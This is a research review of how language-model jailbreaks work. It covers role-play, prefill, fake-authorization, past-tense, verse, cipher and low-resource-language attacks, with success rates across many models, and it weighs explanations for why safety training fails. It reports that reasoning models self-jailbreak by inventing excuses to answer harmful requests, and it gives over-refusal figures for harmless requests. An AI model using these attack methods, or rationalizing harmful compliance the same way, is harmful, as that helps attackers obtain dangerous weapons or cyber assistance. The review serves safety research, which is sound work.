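Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks much better than GPT-4 did. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and they report that all the role-play attacks failed on it, though their table shows one succeeding on 9 percent of requests. Three of the same prompts had worked on half or more of the requests to GPT-4. But Claude answered 59 percent of requests when another model had picked out the sensitive phrases to disguise, and 47 percent when the harmful request was placed among unrelated ones.

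This pattern fits the hypothesis well, since Claude resisted the attacks its training had apparently prepared it for and was weak against others. But Claude also refused a harmless request when Wei and colleagues put it inside the same role-play prompts, which suggests it had learned to refuse the framing whatever the request. Such a blanket refusal would stop role-play attacks under either explanation, because it leaves no conflict between helpfulness and safety for a prompt to exploit. The result would count against the competing-objectives explanation only if the training had stopped harmful role play while leaving harmless role play alone.

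GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern. The most effective role-play prompt worked on 97 percent of requests, but encoding the request and reply worked on only 3 percent, because the model usually couldn't read the encoded text. Wei and colleagues labeled 91 percent of its replies to the encoded requests "unclear", and it also failed on a harmless encoded request.

GPT-4 had similar trouble with a simple letter-substitution cipher, and 62 percent of its replies were unclear. Wei and colleagues suggested that a later model might learn to read the cipher and so become vulnerable to it. Mismatched generalization implies this, but comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 can't establish it, because the two models also differed in their safety training.

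### Open models in 2026

Three years later, some capable models still refuse nearly all direct requests but fail almost completely under attack. The clearest cases are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's external filters. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that these models rely mainly on internal safeguards and let users write the start of a reply.

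In November, FAR.AI, a research organization that tests the security of AI systems, examined the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the testers started the model's answer with the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4 percent.

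Supplying the opening of the reply in this way is called prefilling. It is a stronger version of an attack that Wei and colleagues tested, in which the prompt told the model to begin with a compliant phrase. Their attacker could write only user messages, so GPT-4 could still begin differently. With a prefill, the model can only continue from the given text.

Going from 0.3 to 99.4 percent multiplies the odds of complying by about 55,000, with all requests pooled. If the model's learned preference for refusing stayed the same, then under the odds formula the prefill must have raised the starting model's odds of complying by that factor. This is plausible, given how rarely a refusal follows agreement in ordinary text. But the learned preference may instead be weaker in the middle of an answer, where safety training may have contained few refusals.

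Unfamiliar wording can't explain the result, since Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses almost all the same requests when the testers don't begin the reply themselves. Defenders of the hypothesis would have to argue that the half-written answer is the unfamiliar part. That is a reasonable extension, but the claim would then be about the range of situations in which the model was trained to refuse, rather than the range of prompts in safety training.

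FAR.AI had tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that it refused every direct harmful request. Three attacks then succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested, including terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- a public jailbreak that presents the conversation as an unrestricted test, with 100 percent success overall
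- a false claim that the user has special authorization, with 99.6 percent
- a prefill containing a fake safety assessment that approves the request, also with 99.6 percent

The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. This suggests that it understood the prompts well and that the attacks did not produce harmful answers simply by confusing it.

The public jailbreak took about 15 minutes of effort, compared with 45 for the claim of authority and 150 for the prefill. Somebody had written it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. It worked on the new model without changes.

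### When an old attack is still unfamiliar

The idea behind that jailbreak predates both DeepSeek models, as two of the popular prompts that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023 also relied on an imaginary developer mode. One of them worked on 53 percent of requests to GPT-4 and 78 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Claude v1.3 refused it every time.

An attack can work even when it is publicly known, which rules out the crude version of the hypothesis, that jailbreaks succeed because attackers keep inventing things nobody has seen. The version that matters is still possible, that jailbreaks succeed because they are missing from a particular model's safety training. An attack can circulate for years without any developer adding it to that data. Public discussion of a jailbreak might even widen the gap between pretraining and safety training, by adding examples to the pretraining text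 while the safety training stays the same.

The attack's continued success would be strong evidence for the rival explanation if DeepSeek had trained its model extensively on this kind of attack, but FAR.AI has no evidence that it did. Struppek and colleagues conclude that changes to the model's internal safeguards, "if any", did not fix the known weakness, which leaves open the possibility that DeepSeek did nothing about it. A company may also decide that fixing a weakness isn't worth the time or the added refusals of harmless requests.

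The DeepSeek result and the earlier Claude result give the hypothesis some support. Claude, the one model with some sign of training against role play, mostly resisted it, while DeepSeek, a later model with no such sign, did not. But comparing two models from different companies and years is a poor experiment. Their developers may have differed in how hard they tried to prevent misuse in general, which would affect attack success under either explanation.

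### Refusals and filters in closed models

The leading closed models do better, but it is often hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the model. Developers now place classifiers around many of these systems. A classifier in this role is a separate program, often another neural network, that examines prompts or replies and blocks the dangerous ones. Let c be the share of jailbreak attempts on which the model itself complies, and m the share of those harmful replies that the classifiers miss. Then

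system attack success rate = c × m.

A measured jailbreak success rate of 1 percent could come from either a model that complies 1 percent of the time with no working classifier, or a model that always complies, paired with a classifier that misses 1 percent of harmful replies. Only the model's compliance rate, c, is evidence about whether safety training generalizes.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5's safeguards send queries on some topics to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, so someone testing Fable 5 may be recording Opus 4.8's refusals. Mythos 5, which went to a small group of organizations, had some of these safeguards lifted.

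After a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. In the formula, m fell below 1 percent for that technique, while c may not have changed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports its safety tests, shows the same division. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, the version with stricter safeguards. That finding describes the protected system. Anthropic ran its standard tests of harmful requests on Mythos 5.1, so those results are closer to describing the model, and they were mixed compared with Mythos 5. Anthropic set the cyber classifiers cautiously enough that they also block some harmless work. The November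 models, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), still share one underlying model, with extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable.

OpenAI publishes scores for successive models, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates static jailbreak tests from tests that run over several turns of conversation. The distinction is useful because a developer can train against the kinds of attack in a fixed set, but an attacker who adapts during a conversation can switch to other kinds.

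Bao Yilong (2026) reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Sol, released to ChatGPT users in October, resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget OpenAI tried. The score for safely handling the most dangerous biological and chemical prompts rose from 0.954 to 0.980, which cut the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half. OpenAI had updated its safety-training data on cyberattacks, biological threats and violence, which should help if the hypothesis is right. But the rest of the model changed too, so we can't tell whether the new data caused the improvement.

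Jailbreak resistance also doesn't improve with every release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse and then adjusted the conditions under which both models refuse high-risk requests.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, compares products by how much an attacker would have to spend. It estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) was found for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken, and costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. Cost is a better guide to practical risk than a success rate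 measured with no limit on effort. The comparison still ranks whole products, so a difference between two models may come from their classifiers.

Classifiers have generalization problems too. Wei and colleagues warned that a filter less capable than the model it guards may be unable to decode a request that the model can read. An encoded attack could then succeed because the filter failed, but an outside tester would see only that an unusual format got through.

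Testers can avoid the confusion if a developer lets them switch the classifiers off. SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, had this access before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. One of its tests asks an AI agent to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The test measures whether the agent refuses a harmful task and involves no jailbreak. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), versions with the full production safeguards refused every request throughout the assessment. With the biological classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same conditions.

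SecureBio reported the problem on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the updated version without classifiers refused every request on the test. SecureBio says the versions it assessed shared one model checkpoint and differed in their safeguard settings, so the fix may not have required new training. A perfect score on the original test doesn't show whether the fix extends to other tasks.

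The early version's failures are also relevant to the rival explanation. In some cases, the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping with the evasion. It seems to have detected the hazard and responded to it without refusing.

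## Tests that change the language, tense, style or format of a request

The most direct behavioral test of the hypothesis changes only a request's form and keeps its harmful aim. Poor generalization explains a resulting jailbreak only if the altered prompt still asks for the same harmful thing and adds no new pressure to comply. If the model gives fewer harmful answers, researchers also need to know whether it refused the request or didn't understand it.

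### The past tense

In 2024, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past most leading models. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did these things in the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt worked. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1 percent for direct requests to 88 percent. A single attempt worked 57 percent of the time, so retrying explains only part of the rise. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 0 to 53 percent. With Llama-3 70B, a stricter judge, the past-tense success rates were 65 percent on GPT-4o and 25 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

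Rewording the requests in the future tense worked less well, with 61 percent success on GPT-4o and 5 percent on Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons. Safety data may contain more harmful requests about the future than about the past, which would fit the hypothesis. Or models may treat questions about the past as more innocent, and to some extent they are, since historians ask them. In that case, putting a request in the past tense also changed its apparent intent.

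Results from OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, give some support to the second reason. According to summaries of its reasoning in successful jailbreaks, the model recognized that the request might be harmful but often answered anyway because the question was historical. The attack succeeded on 78 percent of requests, though many answers were less specific than an attacker would want.

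Andriushchenko and Flammarion also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense questions, mixed with ordinary conversations. They used 50 of the requests for training and the other 50 for testing.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

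After training on past-tense requests, the model began refusing harmful past-tense requests that were not in the training data, as the hypothesis predicts. But it also refused far more harmless requests, so it may partly have learned to refuse anything on a sensitive topic. The test also did not measure whether the training helped with other kinds of rewording.

### Verse and stories

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard benchmark as poems, then tried both versions on 25 models from nine companies. The average success rate was 8 percent for the original prompts and 43 percent for the poems. Three open models judged the replies by majority vote, and people labeled 600 replies as a check. The judging standard was broad and counted friendly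 engagement with a harmful request as unsafe even if the reply gave no usable detail.

The effect varied by company. The success rate rose from 10 to 72 percent on DeepSeek's models but from 2 to 5 percent on Anthropic's. Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model answered 1.5 percent of the poems and the largest 6.1 percent. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to work out the request in a poem, which would fit mismatched generalization, but they didn't test comprehension.

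It is also unclear whether verse itself defeats refusal. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-14B, an open model that answered 10 percent of prose prompts and 47 percent of their poetic versions. The researchers removed one poetic device at a time from poems and added it to prose, using 30 pairs for each test. On average, adding or removing a single device changed the outcome in about 16 percent of cases. Adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers, but in all seven a milder word had replaced an alarming one to make the rhyme. When the researchers put the explicit words back into the poems and took them out of the prose, the outcomes changed consistently.

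Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend partly on particular words, which works for plain requests but fails when the vocabulary changes. This is good evidence of poor generalization, though not specifically to poetry. The prompt for writing the poems also included an instruction to disguise the original request, so the poems differed from the prose in more than style.

In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) placed harmful material inside 40 short stories and gave 26 models a task about each story. The attack worked 71 percent of the time, and model size had no clear effect. The unfamiliar form could explain this result, but so could competing objectives, because the prompt sets a legitimate task that conflicts with refusing.

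Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote prompts in 11 styles, including fear and curiosity, and tested them on 16 models. The rewrites raised jailbreak success rates by up to 57 percentage points, and the rates fell significantly when a second model removed the style first. But tone can also add pressure, because a frightened user gives the model a reason to help that a neutral paraphrase doesn't.

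Newer models are still more vulnerable to prompts rewritten in a different style. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, tested several literary rewritings on 31 frontier models. The original prompts succeeded 3.8 percent of the time, and the rewritten ones between 36.8 and 65.0 percent, depending on the method. They attribute this to weak generalization, but the rewritings also conceal the user's goal, so the benchmark can't isolate that cause.

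### Languages with little training text

Some of the best-known early evidence for the hypothesis came from translating requests. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported that translation into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training, worked about as well as sophisticated jailbreaks. Some models still refuse less often in these languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models refused an average of 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in medium-resource languages and 43.9 percent in low-resource languages. They often still answered harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the lower refusal rate.

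Commercial models have become harder to jailbreak by translation alone. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven of them in English and four African languages, using 47 requests that had passed a strict check of translation quality. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10 percent of the time in any language. They report that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 83 percent of such requests in Kiswahili in 2023. Language affected how often the models gave irrelevant answers, but its effect on how often they gave harmful ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

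In longer conversations, the rarer languages were less effective for the attacker. Attacks succeeded 73 percent of the time in English and 46 percent when machine-translated into isiXhosa. When native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, the isiXhosa rate rose to 58 percent. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality was the critical factor. However, human attackers also raised the English rate to 88 percent, and English required no translation, so the gain in isiXhosa may have come from adapting to the model's replies.

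### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A raw success rate can't show whether a failure comes from a weak model, a hard prompt or a hard language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together.

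The researchers gave 315 harmful requests, each in 10 languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most models ran at four randomness settings, making 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt 10 times, producing about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored the responses, and the researchers then sorted them into safe and unsafe.

For a given model, prompt and language, the probability of a safe response is

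P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

- θ, the model's general robustness
- δ, how much safer this model is in this language than in English
- β, the difficulty of the prompt in English
- γ, the difficulty the language adds to every prompt, for every model
- τ, the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language
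- α, how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the English results show how robustness compares with prompt difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. The model responds safely with probability σ(2), or 88 percent. If Swahili has a γ of 0.5 and the model has no special weakness in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(1.5), or 82 percent. If the prompt also has a τ of 2 in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(−0.5), or 38 percent.

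The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from all its τ values would leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages, and kept τ close to zero for them. For the other prompts, they used a prior that pulls most τ values toward zero but allows a few large ones.

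They tested the choice of anchors on simulated data. When half the prompts became harder in translation and none became easier, 60 percent of the chosen anchors had changed in difficulty, which is worse than picking at random. The figure was 27 percent when the mix of harder and easier prompts was like the one they estimated from the real data. If safety training were weaker throughout a language, many prompts would become harder at once, so the method is least reliable in the case the hypothesis describes.

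The model still predicts well, judged by AUC, a standard accuracy measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It scored 0.94 on randomly held-out results, compared with 0.89 for looking up how often other configurations had handled the same prompt safely in the same language. It scored 0.875 when a whole language was held out, with or without τ. So largely the same models and prompts fail in every language.

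If one model's safety training generalized poorly to a language, δ would be negative. If all the models shared the weakness, γ would be high. But anything else that makes models more compliant in that language would change the same terms, so the method can locate a weakness but can't show whether poor generalization or competing objectives caused it.

### More vulnerable in English

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. These included all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek, and two of the five for Claude. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0 percent of prompts in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work had led researchers to expect.

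Many of the 22 configurations are the same model at different settings, so they are not independent cases. Counting each model once gives 6 of 16, nearly the same proportion. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was only about 3 percent, so its ranking of languages rests on small differences. In a second dataset, XSafety, English was again the weakest language for 22 of 53 configurations, but eight of them were GPT's and fewer were Grok's.

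These results refute the claim that refusals are weaker in rarer languages. They are weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which concerns distance from a model's own safety data. A language can be rare on the web but well covered in safety training, and nobody outside these companies knows how much Bengali their safety data contains.

Zhang and colleagues argue that unfamiliar translations are unlikely to explain their findings. They expect that unfamiliarity would make responses to non-English prompts less safe and produce the same pattern in every model, since all the models received the same prompts. The second prediction assumes that whether a prompt is out-of-distribution depends only on the prompt. But a Swahili prompt could be familiar to one company's model and unfamiliar to another's, so unfamiliarity could still explain the differences between companies.

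Even so, the hypothesis doesn't predict that a model will refuse more in Bengali than in English. Training to be helpful may also generalize poorly, though the study didn't test this. If a model learned to comply mainly from English examples, its tendencies to comply and to refuse could both weaken in Bengali, and it could end up refusing more or less often. The English originals may also be more effective attacks than the translations. XSafety's results don't rule this out, because its prompts were also written in English and then translated.

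### Did the model understand the request?

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested comprehension by asking models to summarize each request's harmful goal in English. In four small models, harmful answers fell from 64.3 percent in English to 52.7 percent in lower-resource languages, probably because of poor comprehension rather than better safety. When copyright requests were excluded, the rate stayed about level on requests the models understood (67.9 to 71.0 percent) and fell on those they didn't (63.8 to 53.7 percent).

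Zhang and colleagues checked Grok for the same problem by using a second model to look for signs in its replies that it had not understood the request. Correcting for these cases changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point, and the failure rate in English remained at least six points higher than in the low-resource languages. However, the check counted every refusal as a sign that Grok had understood. It would have missed cases where Grok refused a Bengali request because it recognized one alarming word but did not understand the rest.

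### Did the harmful meaning survive?

Translation can remove the harm from a request, and a reasonable answer may then look like a jailbreak. Native speakers rated 945 of Zhang and colleagues' translations and found noticeable problems in 11 percent. In Bengali, for example, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and it had one of the highest τ values in the study. Errors like this explain some extreme cases, but translation quality accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in τ.

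Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, controlled for changes in meaning more carefully than most studies. They wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They gave five models the same text. A judge model rated 92 to 94 percent of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures as keeping the harmful intent, but only 82 percent of the indirect questions.

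With these controls, no form consistently produced more harmful answers than the original wording. Only 6 of 20 comparisons were statistically significant, and most of those showed fewer harmful answers. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which gave harmful answers to 7.6 percent of requests in English and 13.5 percent in Chinese. Yet 5 to 13 percent of the requests that a model handled safely in the original wording got a harmful answer in at least one other form. Random variation doesn't explain this, because repeating the original wording five times on two of the models produced no new harmful answers.

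The same kinds of rewording also made models refuse 6 to 18 percent of harmless prompts they had previously answered. Small changes of form therefore seem to make models refuse some borderline requests and answer others, rather than cause refusal to fail generally. These changes were mild, though, and Chinese may be well covered in safety training, so the study provides little evidence about verse or Swahili.

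Rewording a request can also make models refuse more often, even when they recognize the wrongdoing in both versions. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), eight models refused 52 percent of requests to carry out misconduct. When the researchers turned these requests into questions about whether the act was acceptable, the models refused 88 percent. The models recognized at least 94 percent of the rewritten requests as misconduct. This fits the view that models can recognize harm and help anyway, though asking for a judgment changes the content of the request as well as its form.

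### Did the judge score the reply correctly?

Most of these studies use other models to score replies, and those judges can also have trouble with unfamiliar styles. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of harmful replies could increase the share a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that placing a short refusal in front of unchanged harmful text reversed 19.9 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, but only 0.4 percent of a Claude judge's.

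Errors like these would hide successful attacks, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that a new attack may also seem stronger only because it exploits the judge. The best protection is to have people score a sample in every form. Zhou, Yao and colleagues did this for English, Chinese and mixed text, and their judge agreed well with a human annotator on all three.

The table compares the checks in the main studies.

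| Study | Understanding | Harmful meaning | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion (past tense) | None reported | None reported | Three automated judges |
| Bisconti and colleagues (verse) | None reported | Check that the type of harm stayed the same | Human labels for 600 replies |
| Marx and Dunaiski (translation) | Separate count of unrelated replies | Translation back into English | Manual review of all replies |
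| Zhang and colleagues (translation) | Audit of Grok's replies | Native-speaker ratings in three languages | Human ratings of 300 replies, plus two other judges |
| Zhou, Yao and colleagues (five forms) | None reported | Ratings by a judge model | Human labels for 185 replies, plus a second judge |

Not checking whether a model understood the altered request matters less in tests that change the tense or use verse, because a model that gives a useful answer to the original request must have understood the altered one. It matters most when an altered form seems to make a model safer, because the model may have failed to understand the request.

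### How far from the safety data?

None of these studies measured how far the altered prompts were from the safety-training data. Most used a substitute, such as how much text in a language exists online, which better reflects how rare the language is in the pretraining data.

*CodeAttack* (2024) came closest to testing whether models refuse less often as prompts become less like their safety training data. It rewrote requests as code-completion tasks and succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on every model tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Models refused less often as the prompts became less like natural language, as the hypothesis predicts. But similarity to natural language is only a proxy for similarity to the safety data, and a prompt that looks more like code may also strengthen the model's tendency to complete code.

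In *Playing the Fool*, Jeong and colleagues (2025) altered images and text to move harmful inputs outside the safety-training distribution. Even simple techniques such as blending images made models less certain whether an input was malicious, and the attacks achieved high success rates on GPT-4 and o1. This suggests the models sometimes failed to recognize the harm. However, uncertainty is a property of the model's response, so it isn't an independent measure of how unfamiliar the input was.

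Researchers need to test which changes to a request get past a model's refusals, because intuition is a poor guide. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that refusal tended to generalize across languages but not across tenses, even though a past-tense question looks much closer to the original than a translation does.

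## Experiments that change a model's capability

Researchers can make a model larger, train it to reason, or let it reason for longer, then measure how often it refuses harmful requests. If capability itself overrides refusal, jailbreaks should succeed more often as capability rises. If mismatched generalization is the cause, they should succeed more often only with prompts that a weaker model can't read, like the encoded requests that GPT-4 answered and GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode. However, safety training may also generalize better in a more capable model, which would make jailbreaks succeed less often.

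### Larger models

Recent studies mostly find that jailbreaks work less well on larger models. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave twelve models 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. In the Qwen2.5 family, the templates succeeded 70.8 percent of the time on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 51.2 percent on one with 7 billion and 12.6 percent on one with 72 billion.

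The larger models also refused plain requests more reliably, and this accounts for most of the difference. The log odds of complying were 2.8 higher for the smallest Qwen model than for the largest under the templates, and 2.0 higher for plain requests. Across all twelve models, the templates multiplied the odds of complying by 5.7 to 18.1. Small models seemed slightly more sensitive to the templates, but that difference nearly vanished once Pal allowed for plausible errors by the judge.

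Larger models therefore start with a stronger tendency to refuse, and a template weakens it by a similar factor at every size. Either account can explain this, because a template could raise the base odds of complying or shrink the learned preference for refusing. The templates needed no decoding, so the result doesn't show what happens with prompts that only a capable model can read.

The effect of size is also hard to separate from other differences between the models. Pal ran the small models locally in a compressed form and used the large ones through online services. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, complied with 25.4 percent of the templated requests, while the much larger Mixtral-8x7B complied with 41.0 percent. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found that ranking models by size did not rank them by vulnerability, since a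 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was twice as vulnerable as a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) removes one of these differences by comparing models trained on the same data. Their mean vulnerability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.784 at 150 million parameters and 0.491 at 1 billion.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examined how size affects robustness in models without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned models for simple classification tasks, then added text to the inputs to cause errors. When the task was classifying film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100 percent for the smallest model in the Pythia family to under 20 percent for the largest. But in spam detection, one model was easier to attack than another despite being 50 times larger. The paper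 also tested safety-trained models, using harmful requests instead of classification tasks, and only these models became steadily more robust with size.

Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from each safety example. When they trained classifiers on attacks, the larger ones needed fewer examples to become robust and often coped better with a new kind of attack. If refusal works the same way, greater capability helps safety training generalize rather than overriding it.

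Some attacks work better on larger models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between model size and average attack success (+0.11), but correlations of +0.44 and +0.50 for two attacks that use meaningful text. The paper attributes this to larger models being better at understanding such prompts and at following instructions. The first ability would fit mismatched generalization, and the second would fit competing objectives. Since both abilities improve with size, the correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

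The attacker's ability matters too. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. Capability was measured with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Attack success fell gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, and quickly once the target's score exceeded it. Four early Llama models resisted much better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning. More capable models may also have had more safety training in general.

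### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak could get an answer but make it worse, since decoding a cipher or keeping up a role makes the model's task harder. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss at Anthropic. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to five Claude models answering multiple-choice questions from five scientific benchmarks. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

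Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five models, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal score (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, with the maximum thinking allowed, lost 7.7 percent (7.1 points). Across all the models, scores fell 21.8 percent on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on the one that relied most on recall.

Much of the difference between models came from how well they could decode the ciphers. When Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40 percent on average.

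A competent answer after a jailbreak implies that safety training only controls when the model uses a dangerous ability, because no rewording could bring back an ability that training had erased. The benchmarks are indirect evidence for this, because the Claude models also answered the questions without a jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues provide more direct evidence. To create willing attackers, they fine-tuned 22 models on about 1,500 harmful examples, which removed most refusals and left general abilities largely intact. So few examples could hardly have taught the models everything they could then do.

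Both accounts assume that the ability survives safety training, so this finding doesn't favor either. The cipher results do support one part of mismatched generalization, because they show that more capable models can use a wider range of formats. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy, not refusal rates, so their results don't show whether refusal spread to those formats too.

### Training on mathematics and code

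Training a model to reason can make it answer harmful requests even when nobody tries to jailbreak it. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 plainly worded harmful requests to open models that developers had trained to reason step by step, using mathematics, science or code. The models complied 60 to 95 percent of the time, up from less than 5 percent before the reasoning training. An answer counted as compliance if it contained even one useful detail.

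In many of these cases, the model's written reasoning contained excuses for the user. For example, it might include the assumption that someone asking how to steal credit card details was a security professional, although nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20 to 60 percent of successful cases, depending on the model, so the rest must have other causes.

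In more than 85 percent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the models' reasoning correctly described the request as harmful and illegal. When asked to classify the requests, the models labeled 95 to 99 percent of them unsafe.

To see whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach measured two patterns in the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model, one linked to complying and the other to judging a request harmful. In 102 cases, they regenerated a sentence that made an excuse until it no longer did. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm score by 2.9, while the replacements hardly changed either. Strengthening the harm pattern after an excuse also made the model refuse more often.

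Yong and Bach prevented most of the damage by adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the model's 1,000 training examples and retraining from the original model.

| Test | Compliance without safety examples | Compliance with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| Past-tense requests | 88.6% | 16.8% |
| Prefill | 92.1% | 14.6% |
| A large collection of jailbreaks | 90.7% | 19.7% |

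The retrained model did as well as before in mathematics and science. About 37 percent of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse, so it had become better at refusing even when its reasoning included one.

These results fit the poor-generalization hypothesis, but the unfamiliar element was the model's own reasoning rather than the prompts. The original models refused the same requests. If safety training mostly paired requests with immediate refusals, it would contain few cases where a model refuses after several paragraphs of problem solving. The 50 examples supplied such cases, and the benefit extended to jailbreaks they did not include.

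The results also fit the rival explanation, that the goal of completing tasks can outweigh the goal of refusing. Training on mathematics and code rewards a model for completing every task. Before any reasoning began, the compliance score was already much higher than in the original model, and the model then answered requests it had recognized as harmful. On this view, the 50 examples made refusing a priority again.

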